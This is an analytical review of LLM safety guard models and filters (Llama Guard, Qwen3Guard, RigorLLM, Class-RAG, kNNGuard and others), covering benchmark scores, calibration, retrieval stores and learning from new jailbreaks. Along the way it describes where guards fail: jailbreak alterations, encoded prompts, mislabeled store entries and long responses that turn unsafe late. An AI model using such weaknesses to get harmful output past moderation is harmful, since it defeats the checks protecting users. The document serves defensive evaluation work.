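With both filters on, violations fell by 65% on average. False refusals rose by 102% in English and by 27% to 62% in the other languages. These are relative changes, and Meta did not publish the starting rates. If Llama 3 alone refused 3% of harmless requests, for example, a 102% rise would take that to about 6%.

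The output filter removed at least as many violations as the prompt filter in six of the eight languages, and it added less than half as many false refusals in all eight. The likely reason, which Meta gives in the later model card, is that an output filter lets the model try to answer a risky prompt safely and blocks the answer only if it is unsafe. Meta also reports there that in some internal tests the prompt filter reduced violations more but caused more refusals.

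In English, the two checks often missed the same violations. The prompt filter let through 24% of violations and the output filter 25%. If their misses were independent, about 6% would get past both, but 14% did. This is not surprising when the same guard model does both checks.

Results varied widely by category. The prompt filter removed 36% of hate violations and the output filter removed 82%, but for self-harm the prompt filter removed 62% and the output filter 31%. Using both filters together removed 91% of hate violations. These percentages may come from very few cases, since 4, 9 and 10 cases out of 11 would round to 36%, 82% and 91%.

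### Llama Guard and its rivals

Llama Guard now has many competitors, including Google's ShieldGemma, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard has two versions: Gen checks finished responses, and Stream checks text as it is being written. By contrast, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons before giving a verdict, and the operator supplies the whole policy. Shieldstral, from 2026, also accepts a policy from the operator.

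*HaloGuard 2.0* compiles scores for these guards, mostly from reports by the developers of Qwen3Guard and Shieldstral, and adds its own. Prompt scores are averages over seven benchmarks and response scores over six.

| Guard | Parameters (billions) | F1 on prompts | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 27 | 0.700 | 0.656 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 0.759 | 0.689 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 0.794 | 0.705 |
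| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 0.881 | 0.809 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 0.858 | 0.814 |
| Shieldstral | 3 | 0.889 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 | 0.862 | 0.836 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (prompts), 2.0 (responses) | 0.8 | 0.909 | 0.836 |

Every guard in the table scores lower on responses than on prompts. The two columns use different benchmarks, but the gap often remains within a single benchmark. On WildGuardTest, Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 0.730 on prompts and 0.664 on responses, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen has 0.889 and 0.789. Prompt scores therefore overstate how well these guards filter outputs. Size is also a poor predictor of performance, since the largest guard in the table scored worst and the smallest tied for first.

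Llama Guard 4 does slightly worse than Llama Guard 3 in both columns, although it did better on Meta's own English test.

Most of Llama Guard's deficit on responses comes from a few benchmarks. On HarmBench, which collects models' answers to harmful requests, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.845 and Qwen3Guard-Gen scored 0.872. On SafeRLHF, which *GLiGuard* (2026) describes as a test of fine-grained harm in model outputs, they scored 0.452 and 0.705. A likely explanation for the wider gap is that the people who labelled SafeRLHF counted many things as unsafe that Meta's policy allows. If Llama Guard were bad at recognising harm in general, it would probably trail badly on HarmBench too.

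Another developer's results support these scores. *RealGuard* (2026), which presents a rival guard, reports scores for Llama Guard 3 and 4 on five of the same response benchmarks, and they are within 1.5 points of those above. On average across the benchmarks, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe responses and Llama Guard 4 caught 53%. For unsafe prompts, the figures were 63% and 64%. At the default setting, either guard would therefore leave nearly half of the unsafe responses in these tests for a second layer to catch.

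The gap between two guard models can depend on how a developer averages their benchmark scores. *RealGuard* weights each of five benchmarks by its number of examples, which gives Llama Guard 3 an F1 of 0.651 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.813, a gap of 16 points. An unweighted average gives 0.717 and 0.832, a gap of less than 12 points.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guards from Alibaba, the Allen Institute, IBM, Google and Meta on 1,445 prompts, a mix of harmless prompts and many kinds of jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard classified 85.3% of them correctly (95% confidence interval 83.4% to 87.1%), followed by WildGuard at 82.8% and IBM's Granite Guardian at 81.0%. The Llama Guard models passed 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts but detected only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful ones. The worst guard scored 38.0%,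 while a guard that flagged nothing would have scored about 36%, because that share of the prompts was harmless. The test did not include responses, and a jailbreak that disguises the question may still produce a plainly harmful answer.

### Guards that judge the prompt instead of the response

A guard model that receives both the prompt and the response may classify the response mostly by the prompt. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested this by replacing each response to 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts with a single space. A blank response is harmless, so the guard should have classified them all as safe. On average, Llama Guard 3 gave them a 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. The test is somewhat artificial because the model's training data probably included few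 blank responses, but only the prompts differed between the two groups.

In its developers' tests, an early version of HaloGuard showed the same tendency on more natural text. The tests used 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one became harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8%, neither in 40.4%, and only the safe response in none. These false alarms typically stop a safe response before it contains anything of substance.

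That early version had an average F1 of 0.728 on the six response benchmarks, higher than either Llama Guard model. A guard can therefore score fairly well on responses while making little use of them, because in most collections the unsafe responses follow prompts that already look dangerous. Further training on matched pairs raised the F1 to 0.836 and cut false positives by 38%.

A guard model's accuracy also depends on which chatbot wrote the responses. Liu and colleagues grouped responses to jailbreaks by the chatbot that produced them. The F1 of Llama Guard 3 ranged from 0.60 on responses from Llama 2 to 0.91 on responses from Starling. WildGuard, whose training data came from a wider mix of chatbots, ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. Some of the groups were small, so part of the spread is due to chance. Even so, an operator would learn more from testing a guard on a few hundred labelled responses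 from its own model than from a public average.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Guard models enforce different policies. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* has 23 categories, while Llama Guard has 14. Llama Guard 4 classifies specialised medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe, along with false information about how to vote, and these flags would count as errors on a benchmark that labels such answers safe. Meta leaves competitors out of its model card because of these policy differences. HaloGuard's developers leave out a benchmark of insults and slurs because their policy treats a rude response as safe if it does not help anyone do harm.

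The problem is more obvious with gpt-oss-safeguard. It has no default policy, so *AprielGuard* (2025) supplied one for its tests. The model's score there depends partly on how well that policy was written, and another team's policy could give the same model a different score.

Label errors limit how finely a benchmark can rank guards. HaloGuard's review of apparent errors found that about a fifth were mistakes in the benchmark. HaloGuard's developers claim the highest average score on responses, 83.63 points against 83.57 for Qwen3Guard-Gen, but a 0.06-point difference is too small to be meaningful with labels of that quality.

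Training data can also give a guard an advantage on particular benchmarks. NVIDIA's NemoGuard has the best score of any guard on Aegis 2.0, which NVIDIA also made, but its average across all six benchmarks is well below those of the leaders. HaloGuard's developers based their new training examples partly on the guard's mistakes on the six benchmarks. They removed exact copies and near-duplicates of the benchmark texts, but the guard was still trained on the same kinds of cases, so it may do less well on a benchmark its developers have never used.

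Testers can also inflate a guard model's average score by picking the best cut-off for each benchmark separately. An operator can't do this, because they have to choose one cut-off before knowing what users will ask. *HaloGuard 2.0* puts the gain at about three points of F1, and its own figures use a single rule for all six benchmarks. The developers tuned that rule on the benchmarks, but when they chose it on one half of the data and tested it on the other, the average fell only from 83.6 to 83.3.

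Even an accurate F1 score usually describes a setting that few products could use. At its published setting, HaloGuard 2.0 missed 19.5% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 14.3% of safe ones. The false positive rate should be much lower on everyday traffic, because benchmarks deliberately include safe answers on dangerous subjects, but benchmark results can't show how much lower. An operator who needs a false positive rate below 1% has to know how many unsafe responses the guard still catches at that rate, which an F1 score doesn't show.

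Guard models that score well on average in English can score lower in other languages. On response labels in 17 languages, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.657 and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.534. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 scored highest at 0.831, but its scores ranged from 0.871 in English to 0.642 in Hindi, where it missed 22% of unsafe responses.

### Whether a guard's probabilities mean what they should

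A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts verdicts into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

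ECE = Σ (size of group / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts. In 80 of them, its confidence averages 95%, but only 60 are right, an accuracy of 75%. In the other 20, its confidence averages 60% and 12 are right, an accuracy of 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size, which here is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16, or 16%.

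Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guards on 12 datasets and found all of them poorly calibrated on responses. They regard an expected calibration error (ECE) above 10% as poor. MD-Judge had the lowest average ECE on responses, at 11.4%, and WildGuard had 18.8%. Across Llama Guard's first three versions, ECE fell on prompts, from 28.5% to 22.9% to 16.1%, but rose on responses, from 22.7% to 23.2% to 24.0%. The guards were usually overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with a confidence above 90%.

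A guard could classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 0.928 but an ECE of 34.9%. The guards were generally better calibrated on the responses to those jailbreaks than on the prompts, perhaps because the responses looked more like ordinary text.

Calibration matters little when a filter only compares the guard's score with a cut-off, because the operator can choose a cut-off that gives the right false positive rate. It matters much more when the filter averages the guard's probability with a store's. In the earlier example, the store's 0.8 and the guard's 0.3 averaged 0.55, enough to block the response. An overconfident guard might give the same response 0.05. With the store's score still at 0.8, the average would drop to 0.425 and the filter would release the response.

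The simplest repair is temperature scaling. The guard's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" are divided by a constant T before the software turns them into probabilities:

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is the raw score for "unsafe" minus the raw score for "safe"

If d is 4, the probability is 0.98 with T = 1 and 0.88 with T = 2. Changing T keeps the responses in the same order, so it doesn't make the guard better at telling safe from unsafe. Liu and colleagues chose T on one small dataset and applied it to the rest, as an operator without labelled data from its own traffic might have to. Llama Guard 3's ECE on responses fell only from 24.0% to 22.0%, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. A second method, which corrects for the guard's bias on an empty input, worked better for prompts but raised Llama Guard 3's ECE on responses to 30.6%.

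Some newer guards still have calibration problems. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the strongest classifiers it tested but give less reliable confidence estimates. Qwen3Guard also gave wrong verdicts with more than 90% confidence at a substantially higher rate than LLaDA-Guard, the guard the paper introduces. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) in the comparison, at 8.75%.

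Guards that reason before they answer may be especially hard to adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for text and images, one that reasons first and one that gives only a label. By the time the reasoning guard reached its verdict, 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, which leaves the operator almost no cut-offs to choose from. When the testers limited false positives to 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. The label-only guard had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The paper promotes a fast guard of its own and does not establish that every reasoning guard behaves this way.

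If a guard's probabilities were reliable, a filter could act on its confident verdicts and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. *UniGuard* (2026) tested this policy with a confidence threshold set so that the guard decided at least 80% of the development cases alone. Under such a policy, a badly calibrated guard can look accurate by deciding only the easy cases and leaving a much larger share of the traffic to reviewers. On unfamiliar kinds of input, the 0.6-billion-parameter UniGuard still decided substantially more cases itself.

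## Experiments that add or remove the store

A guard model's benchmark scores show how much it misses, but not how much of that a store would catch. Researchers measure this with an ablation, running the same filter with and without one of its parts. Two teams did this for stores in 2024. Yuan and colleagues built RigorLLM, which averages a store's probability with Llama Guard's. Chen and colleagues, at Meta, built Class-RAG, which adds stored examples to a fine-tuned guard's input. Both teams tested only prompts, so neither result applies directly to an output filter.

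### RigorLLM: averaging two probabilities

RigorLLM's store covers 20 harmful categories and one safe category. Yuan and colleagues filled it with 330 harmful instructions, 1,080 ordinary questions and requests, and 1,129 prompts from OpenAI's moderation set and ToxicChat that they kept out of the tests.

These examples leave large gaps in the embedding space, so Yuan and colleagues generated more points for each harmful category. They started from a "soft" text, which holds a score for every word in the vocabulary at each position instead of one chosen word, and changed it repeatedly by this rule:

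x ← x − η∇E(x) + noise

E(x) is low when x is fluent and its embedding is close to the real examples of the category. The constant η sets the size of each step, and the noise makes the results vary. The store needs only embeddings, so the team never turned these points back into words. Adding more of these points to the store raised AUPRC.

When a prompt arrives, RigorLLM adds a fixed suffix designed to weaken jailbreaks and has a language model write paraphrases and summaries of the prompt. The store and Llama Guard each score every version, and RigorLLM averages each one's scores across the versions. It then takes a weighted average of the store's and Llama Guard's total probabilities for the harmful categories.

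Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request for help with a crime, altered to get past a language model's safeguards. When the prompt lacked the protective suffix, Llama Guard gave it a probability of only 0.073 of being unsafe, while the store gave 0.938. With equal weights, the score is 0.5 × 0.938 + 0.5 × 0.073 = 0.51, just above a cut-off of 0.5. If the store's weight were below 0.49, the filter would release the prompt. Adding the suffix raises the two probabilities to 0.202 and 1.0, and their average to 0.60.

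The table shows what happened when Yuan and colleagues removed one layer at a time. The last four rows come from 100 harmful requests, altered in four ways.

| Test | Llama Guard alone | RigorLLM without the store | RigorLLM without Llama Guard's vote | Complete RigorLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation set, F1 | 0.738 | 0.765 | 0.731 | 0.791 |
| OpenAI's moderation set, AUPRC | 0.816 | 0.835 | 0.813 | 0.841 |
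| Alteration 1, detection rate | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Alteration 2, detection rate | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Alteration 3, detection rate | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Alteration 4, detection rate | 0.65 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Removing the store lowered RigorLLM's F1 on OpenAI's moderation set by 0.026, about half of its lead over Llama Guard alone. Removing the paraphrases and summaries instead lowered F1 more, to 0.723. Without the store, AUPRC, which covers every cut-off, fell by only 0.006, so an operator might get much of the store's F1 gain by adjusting the cut-off instead.

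RigorLLM's lead over Llama Guard was larger on ToxicChat, with an F1 of 0.749 against 0.609, but Yuan and colleagues did not repeat the ablation there. RigorLLM also had an advantage on both collections because its store held labelled prompts from each.

The store made a much clearer difference on the altered prompts. RigorLLM missed 19 to 28 of the 100 requests without the store. With it, RigorLLM missed at most one, whether or not it also used Llama Guard. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the alterations change how a language model responds to a request but leave the request's meaning intact, so its embedding stays close to those of similar harmful requests.

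### How far the RigorLLM result goes

All 100 altered requests were harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 1.00. RigorLLM does not flag everything. Its F1 on OpenAI's moderation set was 0.791, whereas flagging everything would give only 0.50, since 522 of the 1,551 test prompts were harmful. But an F1 of 0.791 is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to 27%. The altered-prompt test would have been more convincing if Yuan and colleagues had made the same alterations to harmless prompts. If the alterations themselves move a prompt towards the harmful part of the store, the filter would block altered harmless prompts too.

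The version of RigorLLM without Llama Guard's vote still depends on Llama Guard, because RigorLLM takes its embeddings from that model's internal representation of the last token. The ablation shows that this representation kept information about the harmful request that was lost in Llama Guard's final verdict. This is useful for an operator who already runs Llama Guard and could add a store at little extra cost. The result is weaker evidence for a store built on a separate embedding model, and it does not show that switching the guard off would save money.

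The test included no attacks adapted to RigorLLM. Yuan and colleagues took or created alterations designed to work against other language models, including Vicuna and Llama 2. An attacker targeting RigorLLM would look for wording that lowers both scores, and Yuan and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. They also trained the suffix against one of the kinds of attack used in the test, which gave it an advantage. The suffix mattered less than the store, however, and RigorLLM still detected at least 96% of the altered requests without the suffix.

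### Class-RAG: showing examples to the guard

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Class-RAG's guard, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on 61,128 prompts from the CoPro dataset. During training, every prompt came with its four neighbours, two safe and two unsafe, and the model learned to give a verdict, then an explanation citing the examples. In use, it stops after the verdict, which keeps the delay short.

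The original store holds 7,050 examples from the same training data. To choose them, Chen and colleagues sorted each concept's safe prompts into seven clusters and its unsafe prompts into another seven, then kept the most central prompt from each cluster. A larger Llama model wrote a short explanation for each example.

Chen and colleagues then tested the system on two other collections, I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion. On I2P++, Class-RAG had an AUPRC of only 0.229 with its original store, while the same Llama model, fine-tuned without examples, scored 0.165. Adding 1,691 examples to the store raised Class-RAG's score to 0.791 without changing the guard's weights, and smaller additions also helped.

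| Examples added to the store | I2P++ | I2P++, average including altered prompts | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.229 | 0.235 | 0.917 |
| 212 | 0.548 | 0.501 | 0.966 |
| 425 | 0.634 | 0.554 | 0.973 |
| 850 | 0.685 | 0.577 | 0.977 |
| 1,691 | 0.791 | 0.677 | 0.985 |

A set of 212 examples gave more than half of the total improvement on I2P++. Chen and colleagues made the smaller sets by clustering the full set again, so those 212 covered its main types of prompt. An operator who stored the first 212 failures found might collect many examples of the same few types and see a smaller gain.

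Chen and colleagues also ran Class-RAG without any examples in its prompt, which comes closer to removing the store. It scored 0.377 on I2P++ and 0.959 on Unsafe Diffusion, compared with 0.229 and 0.917 with the original store. Poorly matched examples therefore made the guard perform worse than no examples did, so the store's benefit on I2P++ is better measured as a rise from 0.377 to 0.791.

This finding matters for a store of past failures because most new text will not resemble any of them. Class-RAG always retrieves four examples, however little they resemble the new text. Requiring a minimum similarity for retrieval might avoid the problem, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

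Showing the guard more examples per prompt also helped, though the gain was small beyond six. Averaged over altered and unaltered prompts, the I2P++ score was 0.632 with two examples, 0.677 with four, 0.715 with six and 0.721 with eight. Each extra example lengthens the guard's prompt, which then takes more computation to process, while a larger store adds almost no computation to each check.

### Why the gain on I2P++ was so large

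The 1,691 added examples came from the validation splits of I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion, the same collections that supplied the test prompts. These splits, which researchers set aside for tuning, contain none of the test prompts, but their examples come from the same sources, follow the same labelling rules and often have the same style. An operator who has just discovered a new kind of attack would rarely have hundreds of labelled examples that match future attacks so well.

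The makeup of I2P++ increases this advantage. All its unsafe prompts come from a collection of prompts for image generators, and all its safe ones are captions from COCO, a collection of photographs. Chen and colleagues assumed every caption was safe. A store can separate the two groups by style alone, because the nearest neighbours of a plain photo caption are likely to be other captions. A harder test would pair each unsafe prompt with a safe one in the same style.

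CoPro also has some odd labels. In one example from the paper, a sentence about a surgeon's "steady hand" guiding a scalpel is labeled unsafe, while a nearly identical sentence about a "confident hand" is labeled safe. Yet Class-RAG and the plain Llama guard both had an AUPRC of 1.000 on unaltered CoPro prompts. They may have learned the dataset's wording patterns along with its definition of harm.

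All three datasets consist of prompts for image generators, most about a sentence long. A chatbot's response can run to several paragraphs, with one unsafe passage among many harmless ones. Chen and colleagues showed that a guard can make good use of new examples without retraining, but they did not retrain the guard on the same 1,691 examples, so it is unclear whether retraining would have helped more.

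### When the labels are wrong

Chen and colleagues tested how closely Class-RAG follows its examples by reversing every label in the original store and removing the explanations. A guard that relied entirely on the examples would reverse all its classifications. Class-RAG changed its classification to "unsafe" for 99.49% of the safe prompts, but to "safe" for only 12.29% of the unsafe ones.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which made the model less likely to label harmful text as safe. This should limit the damage if someone plants harmful entries labelled as safe. But while an operator can easily make the filter stricter by storing unsafe examples, they may struggle to fix false alarms by storing safe ones. Chen and colleagues list this as a problem for future work.

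Storing harmless text as unsafe is the more dangerous mistake, because the guard nearly always followed such labels. But the experiment overstates the effect of a single bad entry. It reversed every label, so all four examples were mislabeled, whereas one bad entry would usually appear beside three correct ones.

### Altered text and the choice of encoder

Chen and colleagues also altered the test prompts in eight simple ways, such as adding typing errors or stray spaces. On CoPro, averaged over altered and unaltered prompts, Class-RAG had an AUPRC of 0.938, compared with 0.908 for the plain Llama guard. On a second CoPro test set, less like the training data, the scores were closer, at 0.920 for Class-RAG and 0.915 for the Llama guard.

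Even these small gains depended on the embedding model. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with one that Meta trained for content moderation, Class-RAG's averages fell to 0.912 and 0.901. The second average is lower than the score of the guard without a store.

Alterations can worsen the guard's performance by changing which examples the search finds. In one case from the paper, inserting stray spaces into a caption about a clock tower made the search return texts about an old man telling stories, a festival-goer dancing and a child giggling, none of which could help the guard judge the caption. With the full store on I2P++, the most damaging alteration cut AUPRC from 0.791 to 0.318.

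RigorLLM's store was much more robust to altered prompts, but the two results are hard to compare because the tests altered prompts in different ways. The RigorLLM test also measured detection on harmful prompts alone, while the other used AUPRC, which also falls when safe prompts receive high scores.

### A newer test with two kinds of embedding

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) describes the nearest recent equivalent of RigorLLM's averaging, a filter that works without a trained guard. It compares a prompt with 50 safe and 50 unsafe examples in two ways. One comparison uses embeddings from a small sentence encoder. The other uses the hidden states of an ordinary language model instructed to classify the text, so that model partly serves as a guard.

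Unlike RigorLLM, which uses fixed weights, the filter combines the two scores according to how far each is from 0.5. If one score is clearly further from 0.5 than the other, the filter uses that score alone. Otherwise it averages them, giving more weight to the further one. For the scores in RigorLLM's example, 0.073 and 0.938, this rule also gives 0.51.

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) measures each comparison separately and then the two combined. It uses two 4-billion-parameter models, one from Alibaba and one from Google. It reports AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe text scores higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the average of the two models' scores. "Medium" texts have 257 to 1,000 tokens, and "long" texts have more than 1,000.

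| Test | Stored examples | Hidden states alone | Embeddings alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, medium | Short | 0.682 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| Harmful prompts, medium | Long | 0.782 | 0.874 | 0.870 |
| Harmful prompts, long | Short | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Harmful prompts, long | Long | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Unsupported answers, medium | Short and long | 0.853 | 0.499 | 0.837 |
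| Unsupported answers, long | Long | 0.607 | 0.489 | 0.515 |

On harmful prompts, adding the embeddings to the hidden-state score raised AUROC by 9 to 17 points. But in every row of the table, the combined score was lower than the better of the two separate scores. An operator who tested the filter only with and without embeddings would conclude that combining the two was a good idea, even though the embeddings alone did better. In one other setup, with a newer encoder and medium-length prompts, the combination scored slightly higher, 0.829 to 0.818.

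The last two rows concern responses, though not harmful ones. Each text contains a source passage, a question and an answer, and the filter has to detect answers that the passage does not support. The embeddings did no better than guessing, probably because a supported answer and an unsupported one can differ by a single word or number. Adding them lowered the score for long texts from 0.607 to 0.515. The rule for combining scores uses whichever is further from 0.5, even when that score is wrong.

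Ronchetti's results also support Class-RAG's finding that new examples can help without retraining. For long harmful prompts, replacing the 100 short stored examples with 100 long ones raised the combined AUROC from 0.721 (confidence interval 0.679 to 0.763) to 0.886 (0.855 to 0.914). As with Class-RAG, the new examples came from the same dataset as the test prompts, although Ronchetti removed any test prompt that shared its first 200 characters with a stored one.

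The hidden states needed matching examples because they change with a text's length, whatever its subject. The small encoder avoids that problem by reading only the first 256 tokens. This limit didn't hurt detection here because the harmful subject ran through the whole of most prompts. When Ronchetti switched to an encoder that reads the full text, AUROC on long prompts fell from 0.894 to 0.847. A single embedding has to summarise thousands of tokens, so a short unsafe passage may barely affect it. Reading only the beginning would be a serious weakness in an output filter, since a response can start harmlessly and become unsafe later. Scoring a long response in sections would make more sense.

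### Whether to store safe examples

RigorLLM, Class-RAG and kNNGuard all store safe examples as well as unsafe ones. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes a prompt filter that stores only harmful prompts. It represents each prompt by the probabilities that the protected model gives to certain possible first tokens of its answer. The filter then measures the prompt's average distance to the nearest stored prompts and blocks it if that average is below a set threshold. The argument for leaving out safe prompts is that harmful ones have similar token probabilities and form a tight cluster, while harmless ones vary too much between subjects for any collection to represent them.

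*From static to adaptive* (2025) takes the opposite view. Its filter keeps hidden states from attacks and from harmless prompts in separate stores and adds to both. The paper argues that more harmless examples reduce false alarms.

Whether the store needs safe examples as well as unsafe ones probably depends on how the filter represents text. If harmful texts form a tight cluster, a distance limit may be enough. A filter that uses ordinary embeddings needs safe examples more, although Class-RAG's reversed-label test suggests that they may have little effect if a language model makes the final decision.

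Some newer systems use the retrieved examples differently. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) gives them to the protected model itself to help it respond safely. In *Retrieval-Augmented Defense*, Yang, Chen and colleagues use a database of known attacks to infer the real request behind a disguised prompt. Neither design isolates the effect of adding a store to a guard like Llama Guard.

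### Filters that use embeddings alone

If a store accounts for most of a filter's accuracy, an operator might prefer to do without the guard model. In the RigorLLM ablation, the version without Llama Guard's vote had an F1 of 0.731 on OpenAI's moderation set, almost the same as Llama Guard's 0.738, but it still used Llama Guard for its embeddings. Other researchers have tested much smaller models, also on prompts.

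Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, fine-tuned a 67-million-parameter embedding model to group safe and unsafe texts separately, then trained a classifier on the embeddings. On a test set from Nvidia's Aegis collection, the classifier had an AUPRC of 0.946 and an F1 of 0.89. The original Llama Guard, which is about a hundred times larger, had 0.930 and 0.62, and a version that Nvidia had fine-tuned on Aegis data had 0.941 and 0.85.

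The comparison gives the small model an advantage. Zheng and colleagues copied the other guards' scores from Nvidia's paper, which counted texts labelled "Needs Caution" as unsafe. They removed those texts from their own data because the labels were ambiguous, which probably made their test easier. They also tried many settings and seem to have chosen the one that scored best on the test set. The results suggest that a small embedding classifier can come close to a much larger guard on data like its own training data.

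In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) used an existing embedding model with 33 million parameters, without fine-tuning it, and trained seven types of classifier on its output, using 26,000 prompts. The best classifier detected 95.9% of harmful prompts with a precision of 95.2%. With this classifier, the full pipeline had an average delay of about 70 milliseconds, compared with the 255 milliseconds the paper lists for Llama Guard 2, but the slowest 1% of requests took more than 460 milliseconds.

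Reflex-Guard's detection rate varied widely between kinds of jailbreak. It caught all 100 encoded prompts when a separate program decoded them first, but only 7% without that step. It caught none of 60 prompts from another family at its default cut-off of 0.25, but all 60 when the cut-off was lowered to 0.03. Ahmed and colleagues report that the lower cut-off caused no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts, none of which scored above 0.027.

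The claim that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027 is hard to reconcile with the precision of 95.2%. The main test set had 2,568 harmful prompts and 2,000 harmless ones. At those proportions, a detection rate of 95.9% and a precision of 95.2% imply about 124 false alarms at a cut-off of 0.25. If the claim were right, there would have been none. An operator should therefore measure false positives on their own traffic before using such a low cut-off.

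One of the seven classifiers works like a store, labelling each prompt by its five nearest training examples. It had the highest precision, 96.3%, but the lowest detection rate, 86.0%. A plain logistic regression on the same embeddings detected 94.7% with a precision of 93.6%, so nearest-neighbour search missed harmful prompts that a trained classifier could find from the same information. Ahmed and colleagues did not test how well the nearest-neighbour classifier handles new attacks once examples of them have been added.

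## Experiments in which the filter learns from new failures

Class-RAG had hundreds of new examples, but an operator who has just discovered a jailbreak may have only one. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a filter can learn from so few examples. It compared fine-tuning with four methods that leave the guard's weights unchanged. Two later systems, AdaptiveGuard and Membrane, learn continually as prompts arrive. All of these experiments are about prompts, not responses.

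### Five ways to learn from one example

Peng and colleagues used six jailbreak strategies. They ran each one on 100 harmful requests to collect examples for the filter to learn from, on another 100 to test the filter against the same strategy, and on a third 100 to test the filter against an altered version of the strategy. Llama Guard 2 checked the prompts for GPT-4o and two smaller open models. An attack succeeded if the prompt got past the guard and the model gave an answer that a separate language model judged harmful.

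The experiment assumes that someone notices the harmful answer after the user has received it, so it skips the hardest step of the update loop, which is finding the failure.

Peng and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to generate variants of each observed jailbreak. They gave the model the jailbreak and a different harmful request, and told it to summarise the jailbreak's strategy and then write a new prompt that applied it to the new request. They did this 1,000 times per strategy, producing variants that cover many subjects but share a method. Some attempts failed, including one about explosives that became a request for help building an emergency warning device. The training sets held about 1,000 variants per strategy, so the team apparently kept such failures and trained the filter on some harmless requests labelled as jailbreaks.

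The five methods used the same variants in different ways:

- Fine-tuning trained Llama Guard 2 on the jailbreaks, their variants and an equal number of ordinary prompts.
- The few-shot method searched the jailbreaks and variants for the five most similar to the new prompt, and put those five in Llama Guard 2's input.
- The embedding method trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on the embeddings of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts.
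- The pattern method had a language model write a text-matching rule for each jailbreak, and blocked any prompt that matched a rule.
- The suffix method had a language model write a reminder for each jailbreak, to be added to similar prompts before the protected model read them.

Fine-tuning worked best. After one observed jailbreak per strategy, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) and that of altered attacks by 93.6% (more than 15-fold). The 240-fold figure is imprecise. With at most 100 familiar attacks per strategy on each of three models, about seven at most still succeeded, so a few more or fewer would change the ratio a lot.

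The pattern method also did well on familiar attacks, with a reduction of more than 15-fold after one example. But it lost much more of its effect on altered attacks, because a rule that matches particular words fails when the words change.

The embedding method also lost more on altered attacks, and Peng and colleagues do not explain why. The method's logistic regression multiplies each number in the embedding by a fixed weight, adds up the results and blocks the prompt if the total is high enough, which amounts to drawing one flat boundary through the embedding space. The variants it learned from all imitated the original form of the attack, and a change of spelling, language or framing can move a prompt's embedding across that boundary. The few-shot method used the same small embedding model to choose its examples but lost less, probably because Llama Guard then read the prompt itself.

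None of the five methods blocks a prompt simply because it is close to a stored one, so the embedding method's weakness is not direct evidence against nearest-neighbour search.

### The effect of generated variants

Much of fine-tuning's advantage came from the variants. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard only on the observed jailbreaks, repeated to keep the training set the same size, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded across familiar and altered ones. Training on 1,000 variants per strategy reduced this to about 1.3%. Adding variants only halved attack success rates against the pattern and embedding methods, and barely helped the suffix method.

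Using a better variant generator helped less. The generators ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Replacing the weakest with the strongest cut the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though a stronger generator did not always lower the rate. The other methods gained little from better generators.

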